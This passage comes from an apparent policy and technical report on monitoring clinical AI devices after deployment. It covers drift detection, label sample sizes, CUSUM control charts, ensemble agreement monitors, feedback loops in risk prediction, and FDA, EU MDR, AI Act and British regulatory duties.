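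Accuracy also has several measures, and a hospital that tracks only one can miss a decline in another. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, simulated a year in which a condition's frequency gradually changed. The model's AUC stayed at about 0.83, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12. The intensive-care model that Kopanitsa followed in real use also declined far more in calibration than in AUC.

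### A change in the data is not a loss of accuracy

Many monitoring systems check for changes in a model's inputs and outputs, because this doesn't require labels. The usual method compares a recent batch of cases with an older one and calculates how likely it is that a difference that large would arise by chance.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their detector, which combined the images with a model's outputs, detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings it covers, barely changed. They conclude that hospitals should monitor the data as well as accuracy. The alarm would have been a good reason to look more closely even though the model's average performance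 had held steady, because an average over 14 familiar findings may not reflect how a model handles a new disease.

Data monitoring can also require many cases. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, their detector picked up a 40% increase with batches of 4,000 images but never detected the shift with batches of 500. They point out that a small provider might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. Sensitivity also varied for reasons they couldn't explain. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 to trigger it.

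*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alarm does not necessarily mean harm. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers, and its final layer turns that list into probabilities. The researchers changed the lists in two public chest X-ray models, but only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. A monitor that tracked the lists raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

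They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring them. The two monitors raised alarms for 97% and 52% of these changes. The average shift in the model's probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, but a monitor of the internal lists was the best guide to losses in AUC. Both models had fallen short of the study's accuracy standard on these X-rays, so the percentages may not apply to a more accurate product. The test with unchanged outputs doesn't depend on how accurate the models were.

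Monitoring can also miss a change if it averages over too long a period. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) ran the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals through a model that predicts death within two weeks. Comparing the pandemic as a whole with earlier years showed no shift in the model's outputs, but a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time showed one in April 2020.

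Laboratory changes produced less predictable results. When two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the change caused no detectable shift. Another hospital's changes in how often it ordered two other blood tests did cause a detectable shift, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A hospital knows when its own laboratory changes a test, so it could easily add a log of such changes to any statistical monitor.

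### A sequence of tests

Dolin and colleagues want to replace occasional manual reviews with formal statistical tests whose error rates are known in advance. Their framework compares a period before deployment, t₀, with one after it, t₁:

1. Test whether the data have changed. The starting assumption is p(t₀) = p(t₁), meaning that patients in both periods come from the same distribution.
2. If they have changed, test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that clinicians consider acceptable. With M for a measure such as accuracy, the starting assumption is M(t₀) − M(t₁) ≤ τ.
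3. If performance has fallen too far, search for the group of patients with the largest fall, among groups above a minimum size. The hospital then collects more labels for that group and recalibrates the model.

Separating the first two steps keeps a hospital from treating every new scanner as a model failure. But the order is risky if the first test uses only inputs. Concept drift can lower accuracy while the inputs look the same, so a hospital that waited for the inputs to change would never reach step 2. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it needs labels. A hospital should therefore check accuracy on a schedule, whether or not the inputs have changed.

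Another version of the second step uses a fixed minimum, such as 85% sensitivity. This would suit a regulator better because it doesn't reward a product for starting from a low baseline.

The third step is the least developed, and Dolin and colleagues present it as an open problem. If a hospital tests 20 separate groups of patients at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that the model will appear to have got worse for at least one group when it has not got worse for any. Each group also needs enough labels of its own. Dolin and colleagues suggest an additional test of patients' characteristics together with whether each prediction was right. This could detect a model that has improved for men and worsened for women while its average accuracy stayed the same.

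They also compare their tests with other methods. Monitors based on conformal prediction tend to react only after prediction sets have grown, and Bayesian methods can estimate when a change happened but not which patients it affected. Models that keep retraining themselves need a steady supply of labels and are hard to audit. These criticisms are fair, but testing a model's performance also requires labels.

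### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a brain-bleed detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a hospital wants to know if it falls to 85%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.85, the number of confirmed bleeds it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 253.

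The hospital has to label far more than 253 scans. Missed bleeds are, by definition, among the scans the software did not flag, so someone has to examine those too. At 50 scans a day, the wait depends mostly on how common bleeds are:

| Share of scans with the condition | Fall to 85% (253 positives) | Fall to 80% (69 positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,530 scans, 51 days | 690 scans, 14 days |
| 1% | 25,300 scans, 506 days | 6,900 scans, 138 days |
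| 0.1% | 253,000 scans, 14 years | 69,000 scans, nearly 4 years |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the hospital knew the original 90% exactly, when in practice someone has to estimate it from a limited test. If the hospital compared two periods of equal size, it would need about 540 bleeds in each, while Scaida's whole clearance test had 188.

Accepting some loss of performance also increases the number of bleeds needed. If the hospital accepts a drop of up to 5 points, from 90% to 85%, then detecting a fall to 80% means distinguishing 80% from 85% rather than from 90%, which takes about 342 bleeds instead of 69.

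A product can also pass because the test was too small. With 25 confirmed bleeds, a hospital would detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% only about one time in six. Dolin and colleagues recommend their performance test to show that a model has stayed accurate, but the test treats the model as acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a pass on few cases is weak evidence. A stricter rule would make the manufacturer prove that sensitivity is still above 85%, which would take about 283 bleeds if the true figure were 90%. A legal duty to "test for performance loss" would require very little unless it specified either this stricter rule or a minimum number of cases.

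Hospitals can reduce the labelling in several ways, all with drawbacks. They can extract labels from radiologists' reports with a language model, as the Emory study did. If the error rate in those labels stays constant, it matters less for spotting a trend than for measuring sensitivity, because it affects the earlier and later periods alike. But a new version of the language model, or a new style of report, could change the error rate and make the detector appear to have got worse. Dolin and colleagues also discuss substitutes for labels, such as billing codes and early outcomes, and warn that these can become less reliable over time.

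Hospitals can also send experts the cases the AI is most likely to have gotten wrong, such as those where its confidence was low. This finds errors faster, but the sample is no longer typical, so the hospital will overestimate the error rate unless it corrects for how it chose the cases.

### Control charts and repeated testing

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital that tests a stable model on new data every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may ignore the next one.

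Factories have long dealt with this problem by using control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a control chart that adds up small shortfalls until the total is too large to be chance. For a measurement x that should average μ₀, the running total for falls is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + μ₀ − xᵢ − k).

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) lists k = σ/2 and h = 4σ as common choices, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement.

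The Emory scanners recorded about 60 bleeds a week. If a detector's true sensitivity were 90%, its weekly figure would vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so k would be 2 points and h would be 16. In this invented example, sensitivity falls in week 4:

| Week | Sensitivity that week | Shortfall from 90%, minus 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 87% | 1 | 1 |
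| 3 | 91% | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 84% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 86% | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 84% | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 85% | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 84% | 4 | 17 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm because five low weeks in a row are unlikely to be chance, even though no single week fell below about 83.4%, the threshold for failing a 5% test.

If the weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve, a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years. It takes about eight weeks on average to detect a lasting fall of 4 points. A hospital that ran 20 such charts, for different products and patient groups, would get a false alarm about every four months.

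Charts can do worse than this on less tidy data. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM on risk models for 16 diseases, with three runs for each disease and a change introduced partway through:

| Alarm threshold | Changes detected | Runs with a false alarm | False alarms in total | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 59 | 1.5 periods |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 27 | 2.5 periods |
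| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 11 | 2.9 periods |

With a threshold of 4σ, nearly a quarter of the runs had a false alarm within 12 periods, whereas the ideal calculation predicts only a few per cent. The comparison is rough because *KAISEN* used a different allowance, but it suggests that hospitals should test a chart on their own past data before relying on textbook settings. Doubling the threshold removed four fifths of the false alarms and lost only three detections, which seems worthwhile for most hospitals.

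*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that CUSUM caught declines in a cancer detector's sensitivity quickly and with few false alarms. However, the decline in its main example was sharp and permanent, which is the easiest kind to catch. Dolin and colleagues consider detecting gradual decline within a patient group an unsolved problem when few labels are available.

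### Five other models as a second opinion

Fang and colleagues at Stanford built the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) to monitor a closed commercial product without needing labels for each new case. EMM runs every head scan through five other neural networks, which the team trained separately to detect brain bleeds, and counts how many agree with the product's answer. If the product reports a bleed and only two of the five agree, the radiologist sees a low-confidence warning.

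They trained the submodels on 18,370 labelled public scans and tested EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. One of the two products they monitored was an FDA-cleared device, which they don't name:

| | Device right | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The device was wrong on 9% of scans when all five agreed with it and on 35% when at least one did not. Agreement therefore helps indicate whether the device is right, and the only device output EMM needs to measure it is the yes-or-no answer.

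The 138 shared errors are the main weakness. The paper's breakdown implies that the device missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and that all five submodels also missed 117 of those. On these 117 scans, EMM would have shown the radiologist increased confidence in a wrong all-clear. Most of the shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits. Radiologists also find these hard, so EMM is least helpful when they most need a second opinion.

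The number of useful warnings depends on how common bleeds are. When the device reported a bleed, acting on low-confidence warnings increased accuracy much more than it increased unnecessary reviews, whether 5%, 15% or 30% of scans showed a bleed. When it reported no bleed, the warnings were worthwhile only at 30%, where they raised accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms and led to unnecessary reviews in 1.1% of cases. At 5%, those figures were 0.41% and 1.4%.

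Even these gains are upper limits, because Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist is always right on a second look. They did not measure how radiologists respond to the warnings, and in the experiments on confidence scores and deferral, clinicians often stayed wrong.

EMM also still needs labels, but for training rather than during monitoring. It became better at finding errors with more training scans, up to about 10,000. Few conditions have a public dataset of that size, and a rare disease may never have one. Stanford HAI's brief also reports that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and racial group.

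Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over months to detect drift, but they did not test this. A fall in agreement might mean that only the submodels had got worse, not the device. If a new scanner made all six models less accurate in the same way, agreement would not change.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a serious complication if they get only standard care. Doctors give them all a preventive treatment that halves the risk, and 20 have the complication instead of 40. In a calibration check, the model would appear to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although every prediction was right. If the hospital then halved the model's predictions, doctors might stop giving similar patients the preventive treatment, and 40 out of 100 would have the complication.

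This feedback problem affects models that predict events clinicians can prevent. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on testing whether predictions change the outcomes they predict, cites earlier work in which naive updates made such models worse. Feedback can also hide a real decline. If patients' risk under standard care rose from 40% to 60% and treatment reduced it to 30%, a model that still predicted 40% would appear to overestimate risk, even though it now underestimated the risk under standard care.

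Software that detects something already present mostly avoids the problem, because a bleed is on the scan whatever the software reports. But if a tool classifies a cancerous mole as harmless and the doctor therefore skips the biopsy, nobody may ever record the missed cancer.

Researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA have proposed several corrections. One, from *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), is to monitor only patients who did not get the extra treatment, since the prediction did not alter their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, so their overall error rate is misleading. The method instead checks whether, among patients with the same predicted risk, the share who have the event changes over time.

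This works if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment. The second is that doctors choose sicker patients to treat, for reasons missing from the records, but the resulting bias stays constant. That assumption fails if doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own impressions. In a simulation where this change coincided with the model's decline, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

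If doctors trust the model too much and treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, almost no untreated high-risk patients remain to monitor. Feng and colleagues found that this substantially delayed alarms when the model had become inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients.

They also replayed hospital records through a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart began to rise in May 2020, during the pandemic, but did not cross its limit until late 2020, even though they had set the limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. A delay of several months is probably typical for a hospital with modest numbers of patients. The alarm did not identify the cause, which could have been new anti-nausea practices, a different mix of surgery or the effects of the virus.

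A follow-up paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares other corrections. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, where the treatment is an early follow-up appointment.

| Correction | What the hospital does | What it has to assume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
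| Untreated patients only | Tracks outcomes at each level of predicted risk | Treatment choices are unrelated to hidden risk, or the bias is constant | Few high-risk patients remain |
| Weighting | Gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their risk | The records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient sometimes gets each option | Fails when doctors follow the model closely |
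| Randomisation | Assigns treatment by lottery, with known odds | Every patient has some chance of each option, which the lottery ensures | Often unethical |
| Overconfidence check | Compares each outcome with the predicted risk under the treatment the patient got | The records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome | Harder to interpret, and can react to errors in a very small group |

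Weighting uses the remaining patients to represent the missing ones. If one in ten high-risk patients goes without a follow-up appointment, that patient's outcome counts ten times. If every high-risk patient gets an appointment, weighting can't help, because none remain to represent the others. A successful model that doctors trust is therefore harder to monitor this way than a mediocre one they often ignore.

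In the simulations, a monitor that ignored feedback was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk rose for everyone, partly because doctors' response to the model had already made the model look worse. It was one of the slowest in some other situations. Among the methods that corrected for feedback, the overconfidence check consistently detected change best. Randomisation helped only when the decline affected the treatment that few patients would otherwise have received.

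Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable, in their example, to check for overconfidence using ordinary records, without randomisation. But this check requires a model that predicts risk separately for each treatment, which many products don't do. It also depends on the assumption that the records include every relevant factor, which a hospital cannot verify. Randomisation removes the need for that assumption. A milder form, in which the prediction is hidden from the doctors of a few randomly chosen patients, may be acceptable where nobody yet knows whether the model helps.

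### What "continuous" can mean for common and rare conditions

A hospital can check a model's inputs and outputs on every case and count alerts every day. Continuous monitoring of accuracy can only mean adding each new label to a running chart, and how soon the chart is informative depends on the condition. At Emory's rate, it takes about a month to collect 253 bleeds. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, the hospital must wait at least another 30 days for the outcomes.

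For rare conditions, false alarms are much easier to monitor than missed cases. If a hospital does 50 scans a day and 1% show the disease, it sees 253 healthy patients in about five days, enough to detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 85%. Detecting the same fall in sensitivity takes 506 days, because the hospital sees only one patient with the disease every two days on average. A dashboard could therefore update every week and look reassuring while containing almost no information about missed cases, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

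Pooling labelled cases from 20 such hospitals would shorten the wait for 253 positives to about 25 days. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 50% at one hospital, the pooled sensitivity would fall only to 88%. Pooled monitoring can detect a fault in the product itself, such as a bad update, but it is poor at finding a fault in one hospital's scanners.

A single hospital cannot monitor sensitivity on any useful timescale for a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. It can still investigate every missed case it learns of, and run a fixed set of stored positive scans through the software after each update or change to the hospital's computer systems. This test would detect a broken connection or a faulty update, but not a change in patients or scanners, because an unchanged model produces the same output for the same scans.

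## What do regulators already require?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not generally require clinical AI to report calibration, coverage or a confidence level for each patient. For monitoring, EU and British law require manufacturers to collect and review data on every device they sell, whereas US law mainly requires them to report harm and malfunctions. None of the three jurisdictions has a general rule on how often a manufacturer must measure a model's accuracy or how many reference labels it needs.

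Many apparent requirements are only guidance, which a manufacturer can depart from if it satisfies the regulator in another way. A manufacturer that breaks a binding rule risks enforcement.

### Binding duties in the United States

US device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which collects the reports in its MAUDE database. If they correct or withdraw a device to reduce a risk to health, they must tell the FDA within ten working days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, but not malfunctions.

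The exception for malfunctions means that a hospital may not have to report performance drift. Suppose a hospital finds that its bleed detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It does not have to report the decline unless it connects a missed bleed to a patient's death or serious injury. That connection would often be arguable, because a radiologist also read the scan. If the manufacturer never hears about the decline, it has nothing to report either.

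Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act comes closest to compulsory monitoring. It lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device after sale. One ground for an order is that a failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which could be true of a bleed detector. After the order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to start surveillance, which the FDA can normally require for no more than three years.

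The FDA rarely uses this power, and its best-known orders concerned metal hip implants and surgical mesh. Such orders suit a suspected fault in one type of product. The agency had authorised 1,016 AI-enabled devices by October 2024 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A decade of review in global regulation and research*). Ordering a separate study for each would be a very different use of Section 522.

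The FDA can also set binding conditions for a specific type of device. For example, its labelling rules for triage software cover confidence intervals around average accuracy, but not the software's confidence in its result for a particular scan.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's main document on both uncertainty metrics and monitoring after deployment is a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek authorisation and how they should manage a device afterwards. The draft explains that "should" in FDA guidance means that the agency suggests something but does not require it.

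The FDA accepts the proposal's main premise about monitoring. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's warning that performance "may change or degrade over time, presenting a risk to patients". The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers have a plan for detecting and responding to changes after sale. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, adds that the plan should be part of the company's quality system, its procedures for controlling product design and manufacturing.

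The FDA also asked for comments on whether a monitoring plan could count as a way to reduce a device's risks, according to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*. If a manufacturer persuaded the FDA to accept a risk by promising to monitor it, the company would probably find it harder to stop this voluntary monitoring once the device was on sale.

The draft is further from the proposal on uncertainty. The FDA wants manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their reference labels and, where clinicians supplied the labels, how much those clinicians disagreed. This is useful because a model can't be shown to be 98% accurate against labels that are wrong 5% of the time. But it concerns the quality of the test, not the model's confidence in its answers.

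Fenwick also reports that the FDA pointed to studies of repeatability and reproducibility as ways to quantify uncertainty in a device's output. In a repeatability study, testers measure the same thing several times under the same conditions. In a reproducibility study, they change something, such as the scanner or the operator. Both can expose an unstable model, but one that gave the same wrong answer every time, with 99% confidence, would pass both. A calibration check on enough cases would catch this problem.

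The FDA's own research on calibration could produce tests that a future rule would need, but it places no duty on manufacturers.

The FDA has been slow to finalize the guidance. For fiscal 2026, officials put the final version on their "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, so the agency aims to finish it by the end of September 2027. The final version would still not be binding.

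In September 2025, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices, specifying that the request was neither guidance nor a proposed policy change (Knobbe Martens, *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In August 2026, it also invited comments on monitoring generative AI (FDA, 2026).

Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, told the FDA that the draft guidance was written for complex devices and neglected simpler ones, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA’s guidance*. They asked for recommendations that vary with the type of device, which is compatible with the demand for task-specific monitoring.

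### Surveillance duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) makes post-market surveillance compulsory. Under Article 83, every manufacturer must actively and systematically collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*). The effort must be proportionate to the device's risk. Manufacturers must use the results to update their risk assessment, clinical evaluation and labelling, and to correct faults. They must also carry out clinical follow-up, collecting clinical data to confirm that the device is safe and works in ordinary use.

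Most clinical AI gets more than the lightest level of scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule that puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A notified body must certify this software before sale. The manufacturer must also update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for the higher classes.

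The MDR's definition of an "incident" includes a deterioration in a device's performance, so a fall in sensitivity can count even if no patient is harmed. Manufacturers must report serious incidents under Article 87 and, under Article 88, any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. As written, these duties cover performance drift much better than the US reporting rules do.

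Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), manufacturers choose the indicators and thresholds in their own surveillance plans, subject to the notified body's review. One maker of bleed-detection software might measure sensitivity against reference labels every month, while another might count complaints from hospitals. The second company would learn little about bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed. Cuocolo and colleagues note that the MDR was not designed for AI and contains no requirements specific to it.

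The manufacturer, which has the legal duty to monitor, also depends on hospitals for the scans, the radiologists' reports and the patients' later diagnoses. Many radiologists are unfamiliar with the rules. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, only 29% of those who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the MDR and post-market surveillance, compared with 10% of those who did not.

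Cuocolo and colleagues tried to make the duties more concrete. They asked 14 experts to vote on draft recommendations for radiology, and 12 of the 13 reached the required 75% agreement. The experts want:

- A monitoring system that is available from the day a hospital starts to use the device.
- Data collection organised by the hospital, not left to individual doctors.
- Access for hospitals to pooled performance data from other users.
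- A review of the data by the manufacturer, for example every 6 to 12 months.
- Baseline accuracy figures with "uncertainty measures", such as 95% confidence intervals.

None of this is binding. The last recommendation also falls short of the proposal. Although it mentions "uncertainty", its intervals again describe uncertainty in average accuracy, not in individual results.

For rare diseases, access to pooled data would matter more than how often reviews take place. If a disease affected one patient in 1,000, a hospital that did 50 scans a day would see only about nine cases in six months.

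### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI. This category includes medical devices that need third-party certification and software that is a safety component of such a device. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Manufacturers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

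A manufacturer could meet Article 15's declaration requirement by reporting sensitivity and specificity, since the article does not name calibration, coverage or any other uncertainty-aware metric. European standards could later call for such metrics. A regulator that wanted to require them could therefore build on the existing law, but would still have to decide which ones suit each task.

Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell the AI, to follow a monitoring plan. They must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. A device manufacturer may combine this plan with the one it already keeps under the MDR.

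The Act gives hospitals duties of their own, whereas the MDR largely does not. According to Cuocolo and colleagues, hospitals must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, control the quality of input data, watch for unexpected outputs and report relevant incidents. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

A six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough to check software that detects brain bleeds, because the radiologist's report arrives the same day. It may be too short for software that looks for early cancer, because a missed tumour can take years to come to light. By then, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the software's results. A rule on monitoring accuracy would have to base the retention period on how long reference labels take to arrive.

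These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, July 2026). The previous deadline for those products was August 2027. Devices already on sale by 2 August 2028 will generally come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly, so an unaltered model could remain outside Articles 15 and 72 for years. Its manufacturer would still have to meet the MDR's surveillance duties.

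It is also unclear which tools count as high-risk. Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI in radiology*, note that the Act has exemptions for narrow procedural tasks, which might include improving the wording of a report. They warn that software that does this can change the report's meaning and so affect treatment. They consider triage tools high-risk, but asked the European Commission to clarify how the Act treats them.

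### The British rules and what the AI Airlock found

Great Britain has its own device law, while Northern Ireland follows EU regulations. Post-market surveillance rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan for each device. Like the EU rules, they emphasize actively collecting data over waiting for complaints.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces these rules, acknowledges their limits in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The report says the rules assume changes in performance are "discrete and detectable", with action usually following an identifiable incident. Some AI systems change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe. The agency says manufacturers are unsure what to monitor, how often, and which signals indicate a meaningful change. A requirement for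 continuous, task-specific monitoring would have to specify these details.

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and the regulator examine how existing rules work on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and selected seven products from 51 applications. Five of them illustrate different problems with monitoring:

| Product | Task | Problem |
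|---|---|---|
| Eye2Gene | Identifying inherited eye diseases | Few patients, and genetic tests that are often inconclusive |
| DeepX AI | Sorting skin lesions by cancer risk | Good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some skin tones |
| Octopath | Finding cancer on tissue slides | Sensitivity of about 91% that varied noticeably from week to week |
| PANProfiler | Predicting laboratory results from slides of bowel cancer | The test used for comparison may itself be imperfect |
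| TORTUS | Drafting notes from consultations | Users may check less carefully as they come to trust it |

Octopath's developers attributed the weekly variation to changes in patients. That may be right, but chance could produce a similar pattern if the software saw only about 60 positive cases a week. The MHRA concluded that statistically detectable changes differ from clinically important ones, and that manufacturers should base their thresholds on clinical importance. This is sound advice, although a threshold also needs enough cases to be reliable.

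A rule that fixed expert review as the standard for every product could also penalise software for being better than the experts. Octopath reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. If a hospital used the pathologists' counts as reference labels, many of the software's correct detections would look like false alarms.

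The TORTUS results suggest that monitoring should include the users. The product's real-world precision was 0.989, or roughly one error in 90. Participants in the MHRA's workshops thought users who see so few errors may stop looking for them. They proposed tracking how long clinicians spend on a review and how much they edit. Hospitals can collect both measures without reference labels. However, the measures are indirect, since an experienced clinician may work faster without being careless.

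The Airlock came closest to uncertainty-aware metrics in its work on laboratory tests. The MHRA suggests that a device that reads tissue slides may need to show how often it gives a definite result and how it handles indeterminate cases. PANProfiler's developer uses the term "test replacement rate" for the share of cases in which the software gives a definite result rather than deferring, because such a result could save the laboratory a further test. The MHRA notes that standard evaluations of diagnostic tests do not include this rate.

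A manufacturer could raise this rate by letting the software answer when it is less certain, so a regulator would also need a deferral curve.

In this phase, the agency recommends guidance on change control plans, on which software counts as a device, and on metrics for AI-based laboratory tests, as well as a wider effort to govern products outside device law. These four recommendations would not by themselves require uncertainty reporting or accuracy monitoring.

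### The National Commission's recommendations

In Britain, the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that current regulation is enough to ensure safety and performance, and about 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. People who answer an open call tend to have strong views, so these percentages don't show what clinicians or manufacturers think in general.

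The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission recommends continuous, real-world monitoring of AI-enabled devices throughout their working lives. It also recommends staged authorisation, in which new models would first work under close supervision, and manufacturers would have to demonstrate their safety and performance in use before getting fuller authorisation.

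Staged authorisation would give manufacturers a stronger incentive to measure accuracy after sale. Under ordinary surveillance, a company is already free to sell its product, so the measurements can only reveal problems. A company with staged authorisation would need the measurements to get full access to the market. Participating hospitals would also know from the start that they had to supply data.

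Other recommendations would fill specific gaps in the current rules. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for companies that break the law. The commission would also spread responsibility more widely, with contracts that specify what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each do. This would address a weakness of the EU system, which gives the manufacturer most of the duty to monitor even though the hospital has most of the evidence.

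The press release includes a general principle about uncertainty but does not specify a metric. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the commission's technology group, said that monitoring means "being honest about the uncertainties in these systems", so that patients and clinicians know when to question an output. The release does not mention calibration, coverage or deferral. A manufacturer could add a general warning to its instructions and claim to have followed the principle.

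The recommendations are advisory, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a cross-government response on how to take them forward. The BMJ editorial *Regulating AI in healthcare* questions whether regulatory capacity and infrastructure can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to wider use. Minutes from the National AI Commission show that commissioners also discussed whether healthcare providers are able to monitor devices after deployment; a duty to monitor would achieve little in hospitals without the staff to do it.

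### How many devices have a surveillance plan?

The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite for surveillance plans probably comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues. They examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 9.0% (about 62) included a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

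The 9% figure is based on public documents, and a manufacturer may have a monitoring plan in its internal files that the public summary omits. A prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, is also more demanding than a monitoring plan, which might involve only reviewing complaints. The share of devices with some kind of plan could therefore be much higher. The figure is better evidence that outsiders can't tell which devices have one.

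Reports about testing before sale are incomplete too. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that about 43% of AI devices authorised or recognised by the FDA lacked clinical validation data, and that only 28% had undergone prospective testing. These percentages are not comparable with the 9%, because they concern evidence about whether a device worked before it was sold.

Counting monitoring plans would be even less informative in the EU, where the law already requires every manufacturer to have one. Even full compliance would not show whether anybody had compared a model's outputs with reference labels. A more useful measure would be the share of devices for which the manufacturer has published an accuracy figure from ordinary use in the past year.

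### Clinical AI outside device law

A stronger device rule would not cover all clinical AI, because US law has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation since 2016. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests a drug from a patient's record and cites the relevant guideline might qualify, but software that detects bleeding on scans can't.

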